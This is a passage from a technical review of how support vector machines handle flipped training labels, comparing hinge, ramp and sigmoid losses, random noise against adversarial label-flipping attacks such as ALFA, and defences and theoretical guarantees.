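where M is a large constant. This is a mixed-integer problem, because w and ξ can take any value but each z must be 0 or 1. The five-point example has 32 possible choices of z. The best is to set aside only the flipped point, so the solution with objective 2.22 is the global minimum. An integer solver can rule out many choices at once and prove that its answer is optimal, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of examples. Collobert and colleagues call an integer method for a related problem, in which some labels are missing, intractable for large data sets.

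Allowing each z to take any value between 0 and 1 makes the problem convex but brings back the hinge loss. The smallest penalty that covers a shortfall of 1 - m is now 2(1 - m)/M, reached by setting z to (1 - m)/M. This is an ordinary hinge loss with a smaller C. No other convex function of a single margin can usefully bound the ramp loss from below, because a convex function that never exceeds 2 must be constant. Better convex approximations have to treat the examples jointly. For the missing-label problem, Collobert and colleagues put the computational complexity of such methods at the fourth power of the number of examples or worse, which limited them to a few hundred examples in 2006.

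### Filtering the data by loss

A training method can skip the examples with the highest losses instead of truncating the loss. *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Haddock, Ma and Rebrova, September 2026) studies a method of this kind. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent updates the classifier with one randomly chosen example at a time. The filtered version draws k examples, computes their current losses, keeps the fraction q with the lowest losses, and picks one of these at random for the update. Setting q = 1 gives the ordinary method, and q = 1/k always picks the example with the lowest loss of the k.

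Filtering ignores a fixed share of the examples, whereas the ramp loss ignores however many fall below a fixed margin threshold. Filtering therefore limits how many correct examples a bad start can exclude. In the five-point example, suppose each round leaves out only the point with the highest hinge loss and retrains fully on the rest. From the bad start, the first round leaves out the point at -2 and gives a boundary at 4. The flipped point then has the highest loss, and retraining without it gives the correct boundary at 1.5. However, filtering requires knowing roughly how many labels are wrong, while the ramp loss doesn't.

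Haddock and colleagues tested the hinge loss on 200 points from two well-separated clouds. They flipped either 1% of the labels, all in one class, or 5%, in one class or both. At every step, their method computed all 200 losses and kept a share equal to the true share of correct labels. In each case, it reached a lower loss on the correctly labelled points than ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and its weights were closer to those learned from clean data. The improvement in loss was slight with 1% of labels flipped and substantial with 5%, but at 5% the two methods' boundaries looked almost the same.

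That is weak evidence of better clean accuracy. The clouds are so far apart that the best boundary would misclassify only about one point in 400, and many other boundaries would do nearly as well. The filter also evaluated 200 losses for each update, so comparing the methods by number of updates leaves out most of its computation.

In further runs with 10% to 40% of labels flipped, results were best when q was close to the share of correct labels. Always choosing the example with the lowest loss worked badly, and the loss on correct examples rose during training. An example with a margin above 1 has no hinge loss to reduce, so an update on it only shrinks the weights.

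Haddock and colleagues prove that their method converges under conditions that the hinge loss doesn't meet because it has a kink. The main theorem also requires the filter to reject more examples than are corrupted, but in the tests with all 200 losses, the filter rejected exactly as many as were corrupted.

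## Do truncated losses beat the hinge loss in experiments with random flips?

The symmetry theorem predicts that the ramp and sigmoid losses tolerate uniform noise, but it assumes unlimited data and a solver that finds the global minimum. Ghosh and colleagues tested the prediction on ten data sets in 2014. Both losses usually did better than the hinge loss, but the gap ranged from zero to about 20 percentage points. Later comparisons mostly found smaller gaps, and in some of them an ordinary convex loss did as well as a nonconvex one.

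### The 2014 experiments

Five of the data sets were synthetic, with classes that were perfectly separable before any labels were flipped. The other five came from the public UCI repository and had 270 to 683 examples each. In each of ten repetitions, Ghosh and colleagues set aside a random quarter of the examples for testing, flipped labels in the rest, and measured accuracy on the clean quarter.

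Uniform noise ranged from 10% to 40%. There was also input-dependent noise, with a flip rate between 20% and 35% that depended on an example's first two features, and class-conditional noise. (The text gives the class-conditional rates as 30% and 10%, but a results table gives 40% and 20%.)

The experiments varied the solver as well as the loss. For linear classifiers, they used gradient descent to minimise the ramp and sigmoid losses, and the LIBSVM library to train the support vector machine. With kernels, they minimised the ramp loss using the concave-convex procedure, starting from the ordinary support vector machine's solution.

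### Class shapes that mislead the hinge loss

The largest gap in accuracy was on a synthetic dataset with two features and a correct boundary at x₁ = 0. In each class, 45% of the examples lie within one unit of this boundary and 50% lie in a distant cluster, 3 to 4 units away for the negatives and 9 to 10 units away for the positives. The remaining 5% are spread widely. With 10% uniform noise, the support vector machine's accuracy was 77.8%. The ramp and sigmoid losses stayed at least 96% accurate even with 40% noise.

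A simplified version of the data explains the drop. In this version, every example lies at the centre of its cluster, so the negatives are at -3.5 and -0.5 and the positives are at 0.5 and 9.5. All four clusters are equally common. The table compares two boundaries when η = 0.1.

| w | Boundary | Margins at -3.5, -0.5, 0.5 and 9.5 | Expected hinge loss | Expected ramp loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
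| 2 | 0 | 7, 1, 1, 19 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2/13 | 3 | 1, 0.54, -0.38, 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

With the correct boundary, a flipped example at 9.5 has a hinge loss of 20. Moving the boundary to 3 allows a much smaller w, which removes most of that loss but misclassifies the positives at 0.5. The average hinge loss is lower with the boundary at 3 whenever the noise rate is above 1/15, or about 6.7%. In the full data, such a boundary would give an accuracy of about 77%, close to the measured figure.

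Least squares also fails here, even when every label is correct. When the classes are balanced, its boundary passes through the mean of all the inputs, at about x₁ = 1.5, which leaves the nearby positives on the wrong side.

Another synthetic set has 3,000 negatives spread over a strip ten units wide and 1,000 positives in a strip one unit wide. The support vector machine's accuracy fell to 92.3% at 10% noise and 75.8% at 40%, while the ramp and sigmoid losses stayed above 99%. Always predicting the larger class would score 75%, so at 40% noise the support vector machine did barely better. Even with unlimited data, giving every input a score of -1 would minimize the expected hinge loss at that noise rate. A similar set with 50 features showed the same pattern.

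Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the hinge loss is most vulnerable when examples are unevenly distributed within a class, or when one class is larger than the other and the two cover regions of different shapes. In both cases, many examples lie much further from the correct boundary than others, as in Long and Servedio's four examples. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, because the wrong boundary has a lower expected hinge loss than the correct one.

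### Symmetric classes

The other two synthetic sets have balanced, symmetric classes. One has 3,000 points spread evenly over a 20-dimensional cube. On this set, the support vector machine's accuracy fell to 89.8% under uniform noise, compared with about 93% for the ramp and sigmoid losses. Under class-conditional noise, its accuracy was 86%, compared with about 95% for the other two.

The other is a two-by-two checkerboard of 4,000 points, in which diagonally opposite squares belong to the same class. A linear classifier can't separate these classes, so the test used kernels.

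| Kernel | Uniform noise | Hinge accuracy | Ramp accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadratic | 15% | 90.3% | 99.3% |
| Quadratic | 30% | 81.0% | 98.5% |
| Gaussian | 0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Gaussian | 15% | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| Gaussian | 30% | 93.6% | 96.3% |

The drop with the quadratic kernel has a different cause from the failures above. Reflecting the checkerboard about either of its centre lines swaps the classes, so reflecting a classifier in the same way and reversing its sign leaves its expected hinge loss unchanged. Because the loss is convex, averaging a classifier with these reflected versions can't raise that loss. The averaging reduces any quadratic score to a multiple of (x₁ - 2)(x₂ - 2), which has exactly the right boundary. With unlimited data, minimizing the hinge loss would therefore give the correct classifier at any uniform noise rate below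 one half.

The 81.0% must then come from the limited sample, which had at most 3,000 training examples, or from the solver. Flipped labels at inputs with large coordinates shift the boundary more under a quadratic kernel than under a Gaussian one, which may be why the hinge loss did much better with the Gaussian kernel. A similar symmetry argument applies to the 20-dimensional cube. More data should help the hinge loss on these two sets.

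### Small real data sets

The gaps were smaller on the UCI data. In the table, moderate noise is 20% for the two linear classifiers and 15% for the three with a Gaussian kernel, and heavy noise is 40% and 30%, respectively. Each cell gives the hinge accuracy first and the ramp accuracy second.

| Data set | Kernel | No flips | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | linear | 85.2%, 84.7% | 79.0%, 81.2% | 70.3%, 75.1% |
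| Breast cancer | linear | 96.8%, 97.7% | 96.3%, 97.1% | 88.8%, 93.2% |
| Balance | Gaussian | 99.3%, 99.3% | 96.1%, 97.7% | 82.1%, 92.1% |
| Heart | Gaussian | 82.6%, 83.3% | 80.6%, 84.1% | 77.4%, 79.1% |
| Vote | Gaussian | 94.5%, 94.5% | 90.7%, 90.4% | 81.2%, 85.3% |

At moderate noise, most of these differences are too small to interpret. Ionosphere has 351 examples, with about 88 in each test set, so one prediction changes the accuracy by more than a percentage point. The standard error of the accuracy on one test set is about four percentage points. Averaging over ten random splits reduces this error, but the splits are not independent because they reuse the same 351 examples.

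Under heavy noise, the ramp loss was more accurate than the hinge loss on all five data sets, which is stronger evidence for the ramp loss than the gap on any single data set. The size of the ten-point lead on Balance is the least certain, because accuracy across repetitions had a standard deviation of 11 points for the hinge loss and 7 for the ramp loss.

In theory, least squares tolerates uniform noise when the classifier is linear. Yet at 40% noise its accuracy fell to 69.2% on Ionosphere and 88.1% on breast cancer, slightly below the hinge loss on both. This drop must come mainly from having too few examples for so much noise. The hinge loss's accuracy may have dropped for the same reason, so these results are weak evidence for the failure that Long and Servedio described.

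On the breast cancer data with class-conditional noise, accuracy was 95.4% with the 0-1 loss and 89.4% with the ramp loss, though both losses are symmetric. The hinge loss reached 86.1%. These experiments did not use the reweighting that the tolerance theorem requires for unequal flip rates. But the method that minimised the 0-1 loss lost almost no accuracy without it, so part of the ramp loss's drop probably came from its solver or its shape.

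### Did the hinge loss get a fair test?

Ghosh and colleagues tried only 10, 100, 500 and 1000 for the penalty parameter C. These values all regularise weakly, and the smallest is ten times scikit-learn's default. The guarantee of van Rooyen and colleagues for strongly regularised machines requires a far smaller C, at most about 0.00003 for the 20-dimensional cube. The experiments therefore did not test a strongly regularised hinge loss, or even one with ordinary settings.

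A smaller C would have helped on some data sets but not others. On the data with distant clusters, an SVM with a very small C and no offset becomes a centroid classifier, which would classify over 99% of the examples correctly at any uniform noise rate below one half, given enough data. But LIBSVM fits an offset, which a tiny C leaves almost undetermined when the classes are balanced. On the data with three times as many negatives as positives, no C would help at 40% noise, because giving every input a score of -1 has the lowest expected hinge loss and, since it needs no weights, the lowest penalty.

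Ghosh and colleagues report each method's result at its best setting, out of four values of C for the hinge loss and two or three values of the steepness β for the others. They held back a third of the training data for validation but don't say whether they used it to choose the settings. If they chose them by test accuracy instead, every figure is somewhat too high, though that wouldn't clearly favour the ramp loss, because the hinge loss had more settings to choose from. The narrow range of C tried for the hinge loss is a more serious problem.

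### Is it the nonconvexity that helps?

Van Rooyen and colleagues compared the hinge loss with several other convex losses and two nonconvex ones, the TangentBoost loss and the t-logistic loss. They trained linear classifiers with almost no regularisation and averaged the results over 125 trials. The table gives the error rates when 20% of labels were flipped.

| Data set | Hinge | Log loss | Squared error | TangentBoost | t-logistic |
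|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 20% | 19% | 18% | 18% | 21% |
| Digits, 0 against 7 | 19% | 9% | 5% | 6% | 15% |
| Splice (DNA sequences) | 21% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 24% |
| Housing | 6% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 8% |

On the digits and the DNA sequences, TangentBoost had about a third of the hinge loss's error. Squared error did equally well on both datasets and the log loss was close behind, although these two losses are convex. Anyone who compared only TangentBoost and the hinge loss would probably have attributed the difference in error to TangentBoost's nonconvex shape.

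The t-logistic loss did worse than the hinge loss on the DNA sequences. Its error was 24%, the same as always predicting the larger class. On Ionosphere at 40% noise, the errors were 31% for the hinge loss, 32% for t-logistic and 30% for TangentBoost, so nonconvexity made almost no difference there.

Neither of these nonconvex losses is a truncated hinge loss, and TangentBoost's isn't symmetric, so the experiment doesn't test the symmetry theorem. It does show that a hinge loss with almost no regularisation represents convex losses poorly. Its poor results could come from the weak regularisation, the loss itself or the solver.

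### A wider search for C

*Robust support vector model based on bounded asymmetric elastic net loss* (March 2026) gave the hinge loss a much better chance. It tested seven support vector machines on 15 public data sets with 25% of labels flipped, and searched over 17 values of C from about 0.004 to 256. It used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The test labels must have been clean, because several scores are above 90% and a perfect classifier would score only 75% against labels flipped at this rate.

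BQ, one of the bounded losses, follows a version of the hinge loss for small errors and then levels off smoothly. The table gives average accuracies with a linear kernel, calculated from the published results for each data set.

| | Hinge | BQ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 data sets, no flips | 80.5% | 81.5% | 1.0 points |
| All 15 data sets, 25% flips | 78.2% | 79.9% | 1.7 points |
| Without Fertility, no flips | 80.0% | 81.0% | 1.1 points |
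| Without Fertility, 25% flips | 78.0% | 79.2% | 1.3 points |

The hinge loss did only 2.3 points worse on average when a quarter of the labels were flipped. BQ was ahead by 1.7 points with the flips, but it was already ahead by 1.0 without them, so better noise tolerance can explain only part of the gap.

Much of the increase in the gap when labels are flipped comes from Fertility, a data set with 100 examples. With flipped labels, the hinge loss scored 82% on it and BQ scored 89%, while always predicting the larger class gives 88%. Without Fertility, flipping labels widens the gap by only about 0.2 points.

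BQ also had more chances to find a good setting, because its two extra parameters meant searching 595 combinations, against 17 for the hinge loss. If the published accuracies are the same five-fold scores used to choose the settings, the larger search would raise BQ's figures even without any real advantage. A Friedman test found significant differences among the seven methods, but it compares only their rankings on each data set, so it can't show that the differences are large enough to matter.

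### When noisy test labels hide the answer

*Sparse and robust geometric twin support vector machine via asymmetric RoBoSS loss* (August 2026) reports a much steeper fall in accuracy, though the classifiers may have lost no accuracy on clean labels. It compares a classical support vector machine with five variants, three of which use bounded losses. The first experiment uses 100 points from two overlapping clouds, with up to 35% of the labels flipped.

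The accuracies come from cross-validation on the same 100 points, with no separate test set, and were apparently measured against the flipped labels. The last column is calculated from the formula for measured error rates, η + (1 - 2η)R, assuming the classifier's clean accuracy stays at 95%.

| Labels flipped | Accuracies of the six methods | Expected for a steady 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95-96% | 95% |
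| 5% | 91-92% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 85-87% | 86% |
| 20% | 77-79% | 77% |
| 35% | 62-66% | 63.5% |

The noise in the test labels alone would therefore produce almost all of the decline. The paper's own method had or shared the best score at every noise rate. It led the classical machine by one point, or one example out of 100, at 20% noise and by four points at 35%. These figures can't show whether any of the six methods tolerates flipped labels better than the others.

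A further experiment tested the new method with and without its bounded loss, using 200 examples and 100 to 300 features. Without the bounded loss, accuracy fell faster as noise increased. This comparison isolates the effect of the loss better than comparing six different machines does, but the method without the bounded loss is not an ordinary hinge-loss machine.

### When is the advantage large, small or absent?

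Truncated losses have a large advantage over the hinge loss when the model is restricted, many examples lie far from the correct boundary, and the noise rate is high enough. The synthetic data with distant clusters meet all three conditions, and the ramp loss was ahead by about 20 points on them. *Tightening big Ms in integer programming formulations for support vector machines* (2024) makes a related choice.

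 Citing a 2011 finding by Brooks that the ramp loss can resist outliers with a linear kernel, that paper studies only linear classifiers.

On small real data sets, the ramp loss beat the hinge loss by roughly two to ten points when 30% or 40% of the labels were flipped. Sampling error and the narrow range of C make the true size of that advantage hard to judge.

Truncated losses often beat the hinge loss by only a point or two, or not at all, when there is little noise, the kernel is flexible or C is well chosen. *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* (2025) cites evidence that convex losses such as the hinge do well at low noise but do worse than the 0-1 loss when there are outliers. Collobert and colleagues found that truncating the loss reduced the number of support vectors on handwritten digits but did not improve accuracy. Yang and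 colleagues also found fewer support vectors with their truncated loss when they flipped labels.

Someone with only noisy labels can still check which case applies, as long as the noise is uniform. On the data with distant clusters at 10% noise, the support vector machine's 77.8% accuracy on clean labels corresponds to an error rate of about 28% on noisy labels, compared with 10% for a perfect classifier. A few hundred held-out examples are enough to detect a gap that wide. But at 25% noise, an advantage of 1.7 points on clean labels shrinks to less than one point on noisy labels, which would usually take thousands of held-out examples to detect.

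## How much more damage do deliberately chosen flips do?

The experiments so far flipped labels at random. In one test of a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, flipping 20 of 100 training labels at random raised the clean error from 5% to 9%, while flipping 20 labels chosen by an attack raised it to 41%.

Besides spam reports, *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination* (Demontis, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an adversary corrupting training labels by sending false feedback to PDFRate, an online tool that detects malware in PDF files.

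### The attacker's problem

Let y be the correct training labels, z the labels after the attack and f_z the classifier that results from training on z. An attacker with a budget of L flips wants to

maximise the clean error of f_z, where z differs from y in at most L places.

This is a nested optimisation, because the attacker has to solve the whole training problem to evaluate a single choice of z. There are also far too many choices to try them all. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) searched exhaustively for the best 20 flips among 300 labels, which meant checking about 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation. Picking flips based only on the current classifier is unreliable, since every flip can change the classifier.

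Published attacks therefore approximate the worst case, and the best possible attack may do more damage. However, most studies assume that the attacker knows all the training data and the learning method, which few real attackers would.

### How the attacks choose

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* that an attacker who controls some training data can subvert a support vector machine, though they call their investigation preliminary. Their attack used a rule of thumb to generate many candidate sets of flips and kept the set that caused the highest test error.

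Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's attack, ALFA, looks for labels that the original classifier fits badly but some other classifier fits well, because training will then tend to move to the other classifier. It allows partial flips, so that each label can be anywhere between kept and flipped, and alternates between two steps:

1. With the classifier fixed, choose the flips that best separate the two classifiers' losses, within the budget.
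2. With the flips fixed, retrain the classifier.

The first round has no second classifier, so step 1 picks the correctly classified examples furthest from the boundary. Later rounds favour examples that the new classifier already places on the wrong side, so the flips tend to gather in one region. The attack usually settled within ten rounds and took about three seconds for 300 examples.

*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) revised both earlier attacks and added two more. One treats the labels as continuous numbers and follows the gradient of the loss on the correct labels. The other builds sets of flips that do more damage together. This attack worked best overall but took much longer to compute.

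### Damage with the same budget

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert first tested ALFA on two synthetic patterns, one with a straight boundary between the classes and one with a parabolic one. They flipped 20 of 100 training labels and measured the error on 800 clean test examples. For comparison, they flipped labels at random, and flipped those nearest to or furthest from the boundary.

| Pattern and kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA |
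|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight, Gaussian | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic, linear | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic, Gaussian | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

They write that random flips hardly changed the error, but this is true only of the straight pattern. On the parabolic pattern, random flips added four to five points to the error, while ALFA added 24 with the linear kernel and 36 with the Gaussian.

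They then used ten real data sets with balanced classes and counted the flips needed to raise the machine's error to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The table shows their average results for training sets of 200 examples.

| Kernel | Nearest | Random | Furthest | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 71% | 42% | 28% | 27% |
| Gaussian | 63% | 27% | 17% | 11% |

With the linear kernel, ALFA needed about a third fewer flips than random selection and did barely better than flipping the furthest examples. With the Gaussian kernel, it needed fewer than half as many flips as random selection. But some of these machines were probably weak before the attack. On one data set, randomly flipping only 6.6% of the labels raised the error to 50% with the Gaussian kernel, and Xiao, Xiao and Eckert left the penalty parameter at C = 1 throughout.

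The 2015 study has a fairer baseline because it used cross-validation to set C and the kernel width on each of five real data sets. With 20% of 500 labels flipped, the four attacks raised the error to close to 50% on most of the data sets, while the error under random flips hardly reached 30%. On a synthetic parabolic pattern, with a Gaussian kernel and 10% of 200 labels flipped, the strongest attack raised the error from 2.5% to 21.8%, and the most damaging of ten random draws raised it to 5.9%.

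Some studies of "label-flipping attacks" report much less damage. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) found that a support vector machine's accuracy barely changed until more than 60% of labels were flipped. With two classes, that many flips would make most labels wrong, so the data almost certainly had several classes and the flips were probably spread among them. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels lowered a linear support vector machine's accuracy on handwritten digits only from 84.0% to 79.1%. A drop that small looks more like the effect of random flips than of a well-planned attack, so the word "attack" in a title is poor evidence that the flips were chosen to do harm.

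### Why a few chosen flips outweigh many random ones

The simplified data with distant clusters from the random-flip experiments also show how much an attacker gains by choosing which labels to flip. The negatives are at -3.5 and -0.5 and the positives at 0.5 and 9.5, with 250 examples at each point. Without a penalty on the weights, the hinge loss puts the boundary at 0. The table gives the number of flips above which the boundary moves and all the positives at 0.5 are misclassified.

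| Labels flipped | Flips | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Positives at 9.5 only | 25 | 2.5% |
| At random | 67 | 6.7% |
| Positives at 0.5 only | 125 | 12.5% |

The boundary stays in place only while the other examples can balance the pull of the flipped ones at 9.5. Balancing each flip takes the full weight of ten positives at 0.5. After 25 flips, all 250 of those positives are at their maximum weight, and one more flip moves the boundary to 4.5. Flips near the boundary have no effect until they outnumber the correct labels there.

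Random flips are inefficient because some have little effect and others push the boundary in opposite directions. One attack in the 2015 study avoids both problems. It is more likely to flip examples that the classifier gets right by a wide margin, and it coordinates the flips in the two classes so that they all turn the boundary the same way.

With a Gaussian kernel, a flipped example gains no extra influence from distance. Chosen flips still work because the attacker can concentrate them. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect for a support vector machine with no offset and a C so small that every training example has weight C. The score at a test input x is then proportional to the sum of yᵢk(x, xᵢ), where k is the kernel. To change the prediction at x alone, the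 attacker does best by flipping the labels that contribute most to it, starting with the largest contribution, until the sum changes sign.

Suppose only 65 of 1,000 training examples are close enough to a positive test input to matter. Forty are positive, with a kernel value of 0.75 each, and 25 are negative, with a kernel value of 0.8 each. Their labels, weighted by kernel value, sum to 30 - 20 = 10. Flipping a nearby positive lowers the sum by 1.5, so seven deliberately chosen flips make it negative. Random flips at a rate of 10% change about 100 labels, but on average they flip only four of the nearby positives and two or three of the nearby negatives. These effects partly cancel, and the expected sum falls only from 10 to 8.

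Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found that nonlinear kernels were sometimes more vulnerable than linear ones, which they note seems to contradict the earlier advice to use bounded kernels such as the Gaussian. The theorems behind that advice limit how far flipping one example, or a tiny share of them, can move the classifier. But an attacker who can flip 10% of the labels can combine many limited effects, and a flexible boundary is easier to bend in one place.

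Mohgaonkar and colleagues use their calculation to defend a classifier by working out how many flips each prediction can withstand. They trained a kernel machine equivalent to a very wide neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some of its correct predictions were guaranteed to survive any 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. This figure is cautious because it is calculated as if the attacker could choose different flips for each test image. The small C that makes the calculation possible can reduce clean accuracy.

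### Spreading the weight more evenly

Biggio and colleagues proposed a defence along with their attack in 2011. When the training problem is written in terms of the weights αᵢ, the labels enter mainly through the products yᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). The defence trains on the expected values of these products, assuming that every label flips independently with probability η. Taking the expectation multiplies the product for two different examples by (1 - 2η)², which is 0.36 at η = 0.2, and leaves an example's product with itself unchanged.

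More examples then become support vectors and help determine the boundary. In effect, the correction rounds off the corner of the hinge loss at a margin of 1, so an example's weight rises gradually as its margin falls. But the maximum weight is still C, and a flipped example deep in the wrong class still reaches it. The derivation also assumes random flips, whereas an attacker chooses which labels to flip. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert found that the corrected machine resisted random flips but that ALFA still damaged it greatly.

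Demontis and colleagues extended the idea of even weights. Their infinity-norm machine penalises only the largest weight in absolute value, so once one example has that weight, the others can rise to it without increasing the penalty. They tested it on two overlapping clouds with 60 training examples, after an attack that tilts the boundary had flipped 18 of the labels.

| Machine | Error with no flips | Error with 30% chosen flips |
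|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3% | 60% |
| Kernel correction | 5% | 48% |
| Least squares | 3% | 38% |
| Infinity-norm | 3% | 15% |

These figures come from 40 test points, so 15% means six mistakes. Demontis and colleagues report that the infinity-norm machine was the most secure overall on six small real data sets and about 17,000 PDF files, many containing malware. Least squares also did well when regularisation was strong. The comparison with the kernel correction is harder to interpret, because one of the correction's two settings on the real data was η(1 - η) = 0.5, and no flip rate makes that product larger than 0.25. It also isn't clear whether the attacker chose new flips against each machine or reused those chosen against the ordinary machine.

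The cost of even weights is speed, because nearly every training example contributes to every prediction.

### Training against an attacker

In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) propose FLORAL, a method that trains the machine on simulated attacks. In each round, FLORAL flips the labels of some of the training examples with the largest weights, then takes one training step on the altered data. They tested it on 2,000 points in two interlocking half-moons, after flipping labels far from the boundary of a linear classifier. The table gives accuracy on clean labels at the end of training with a Gaussian kernel.

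| Labels flipped | Ordinary | Kernel correction | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.8% | 94.0% | 96.6% |
| 5% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 96.6% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 86.8% | 90.7% |
| 15% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 91.7% |
| 20% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 76.8% |

FLORAL was about nine points ahead of the ordinary machine when 15% and 20% of the labels were flipped, and it lost almost nothing on clean data. The kernel correction was usually worse than no defence, even though Bal and colleagues matched its noise setting to the share of flipped labels.

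FLORAL's gain nearly disappeared on 50,000 film reviews, which Bal and colleagues converted to numerical features with a language model. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 86.4% for FLORAL and from 91.1% to 85.8% for the ordinary support vector machine. The ordinary machine lost only five points, so these flips can't have been close to the worst case for it. Bal and colleagues had chosen them for their influence on the language model, whose accuracy fell to 77.2%, so the attack may have transferred poorly to the support vector machine.

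Researchers disagree about which flips do the most damage. Bal and colleagues argue that flipping the labels of support vectors does, and FLORAL trains against such flips. The 2015 attack tends to flip examples that are not support vectors, and in the 2012 experiments, flipping the labels nearest to the boundary was usually the weakest of the deliberate strategies. The earlier view is more convincing for a single round of flips, because an example with the highest weight is already inside the strip or misclassified. If it is misclassified, flipping its label makes it agree with the prediction and can reduce its influence on the model. FLORAL may still help because it repeats the process many times, and Bal and colleagues report that it also did well against ALFA and two other published attacks.

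### Do truncated losses help?

There is very little direct evidence. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) suggested testing bounded losses such as the ramp loss against poisoning. But none of the experiments above includes a truncated loss, and tests with an attacker who knows the defender uses one are even rarer.

The example with four clusters suggests that the ramp loss could help a good deal. Its global minimum classifies everything correctly until more than half the labels in some cluster are wrong, which takes at least 126 flips out of 1,000, while the hinge loss fails after 26. An attacker who knows the ramp loss is being used would flip most of the positives at 0.5 instead of distant examples. Against that attack, the ramp loss has no advantage over the hinge loss, because most of the labels at that input are wrong.

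The attacker might also exploit the solver. After 26 flips at 9.5, the ordinary machine gives the flipped examples a margin of exactly -1. In exact arithmetic, Collobert and colleagues' procedure would then stop immediately and keep the wrong boundary, as it does in the three-input example.

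## Which losses come with guarantees against chosen flips?

A proof can cover every possible choice of flips, whereas an attack experiment covers only the attacks tried. Two papers from 2020 gave such proofs, with results that seem to conflict but rest on opposite assumptions about inputs near the boundary. One shows that a nonconvex loss keeps the error within a constant multiple of the best possible, and that no convex loss can do this. The other shows that the hinge loss can still work when an adversary flips a constant fraction of the labels.

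### A guarantee for the sigmoid loss

In *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) study linear classifiers without an offset (homogeneous halfspaces). The adversary may flip any labels, and opt is the share of the resulting labels that the best linear classifier gets wrong. If a linear rule produced the correct labels and the adversary flipped a fraction η of them, opt is at most η.

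The inputs must be "well-behaved", meaning they have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Their density in any two-dimensional projection must also be bounded above, stay above some positive level near the centre and fall off fast enough far away. Gaussian inputs qualify, as do other log-concave inputs, whose density has a single peak and tails that shrink at least exponentially. Some inputs with much heavier tails also qualify.

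The loss is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(m/σ)), where σ sets its width. The solver is stochastic gradient descent with the weight vector rescaled to length 1 after each step, so the size of the margin m is the distance from the boundary. With d features, it needs on the order of d/ε⁴ examples to reach an error of at most a constant times opt, plus ε. With 10 features and ε = 1%, that is about a billion examples, ignoring constants. This error is measured against the flipped labels, but the clean error is at most η higher, so it has the same kind of bound.

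Earlier methods reached the same kind of error bound, but they were more complicated and worked in several phases. Although the sigmoid loss is nonconvex, the solver doesn't have to find its global minimum. With a suitable width, any classifier at which the gradient is nearly zero is close to either the best classifier or its exact opposite, and held-out examples show which.

However, the constants in the proof are far too loose to be useful. For Gaussian inputs, the bound is meaningful only when opt is below about one in four billion. The theorem shows how the error grows with opt, but it can't be used to predict the error on a real data set.

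### Why the width matters

The gradient of the sigmoid loss comes mostly from examples within a few widths of the current boundary. If the width σ is too small, an adversary can flip enough labels near a wrong boundary to cancel the gradient there, and training may stop. With Gaussian inputs, for example, about 1% of the examples lie within 0.0125 of any given boundary, so an adversary who can flip 1% of the labels can do this when σ is much smaller than 0.0125.

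If the width σ is too large, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line over most of the data. It then behaves like the unhinged loss and does not limit the influence of distant flipped examples on the boundary. The guarantee also gets weaker, because it bounds the error by opt plus a constant times σ.

The best width is therefore roughly proportional to opt. Since opt is unknown, Diakonikolas and colleagues try a grid of widths and keep the classifier with the lowest error on held-out examples, whose labels can also be flipped. If flip probabilities depend on the input but never exceed a constant less than one half, any sufficiently small width works, so the lower limit on σ is needed only against stronger adversaries.

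### Distant flips defeat every convex loss

The same paper proves that on some well-behaved inputs, minimising any convex loss that never rises as the margin grows gives an error of more than a constant times opt. A single choice of flips works against all such losses, whereas in Long and Servedio's theorem the data set may depend on the loss.

The construction needs only two dimensions. The adversary keeps every label within some distance Z of the origin unchanged. Beyond Z, it relabels the examples as if the boundary were roughly perpendicular to the correct one, which flips about half of them.

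These distant examples all push the boundary to turn the same way. As it turns, the closer examples push back with a force that is at first roughly proportional to the angle, so the boundary has to turn some way before the forces can balance. A convex loss can't remove the push from the distant flips, because its slope at very negative margins is at least as steep as it is near zero.

The effect is easy to calculate for the unhinged loss, because its weight vector is proportional to the average of y·x. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, the correct label is the sign of the second coordinate, and the adversary relabels the 2% of examples farthest from the origin with the sign of the first coordinate. This flips 1% of all labels, and opt is 1%. The boundary turns by 3 degrees, so the clean error is 1.7% and the error against the flipped labels is 2.6%.

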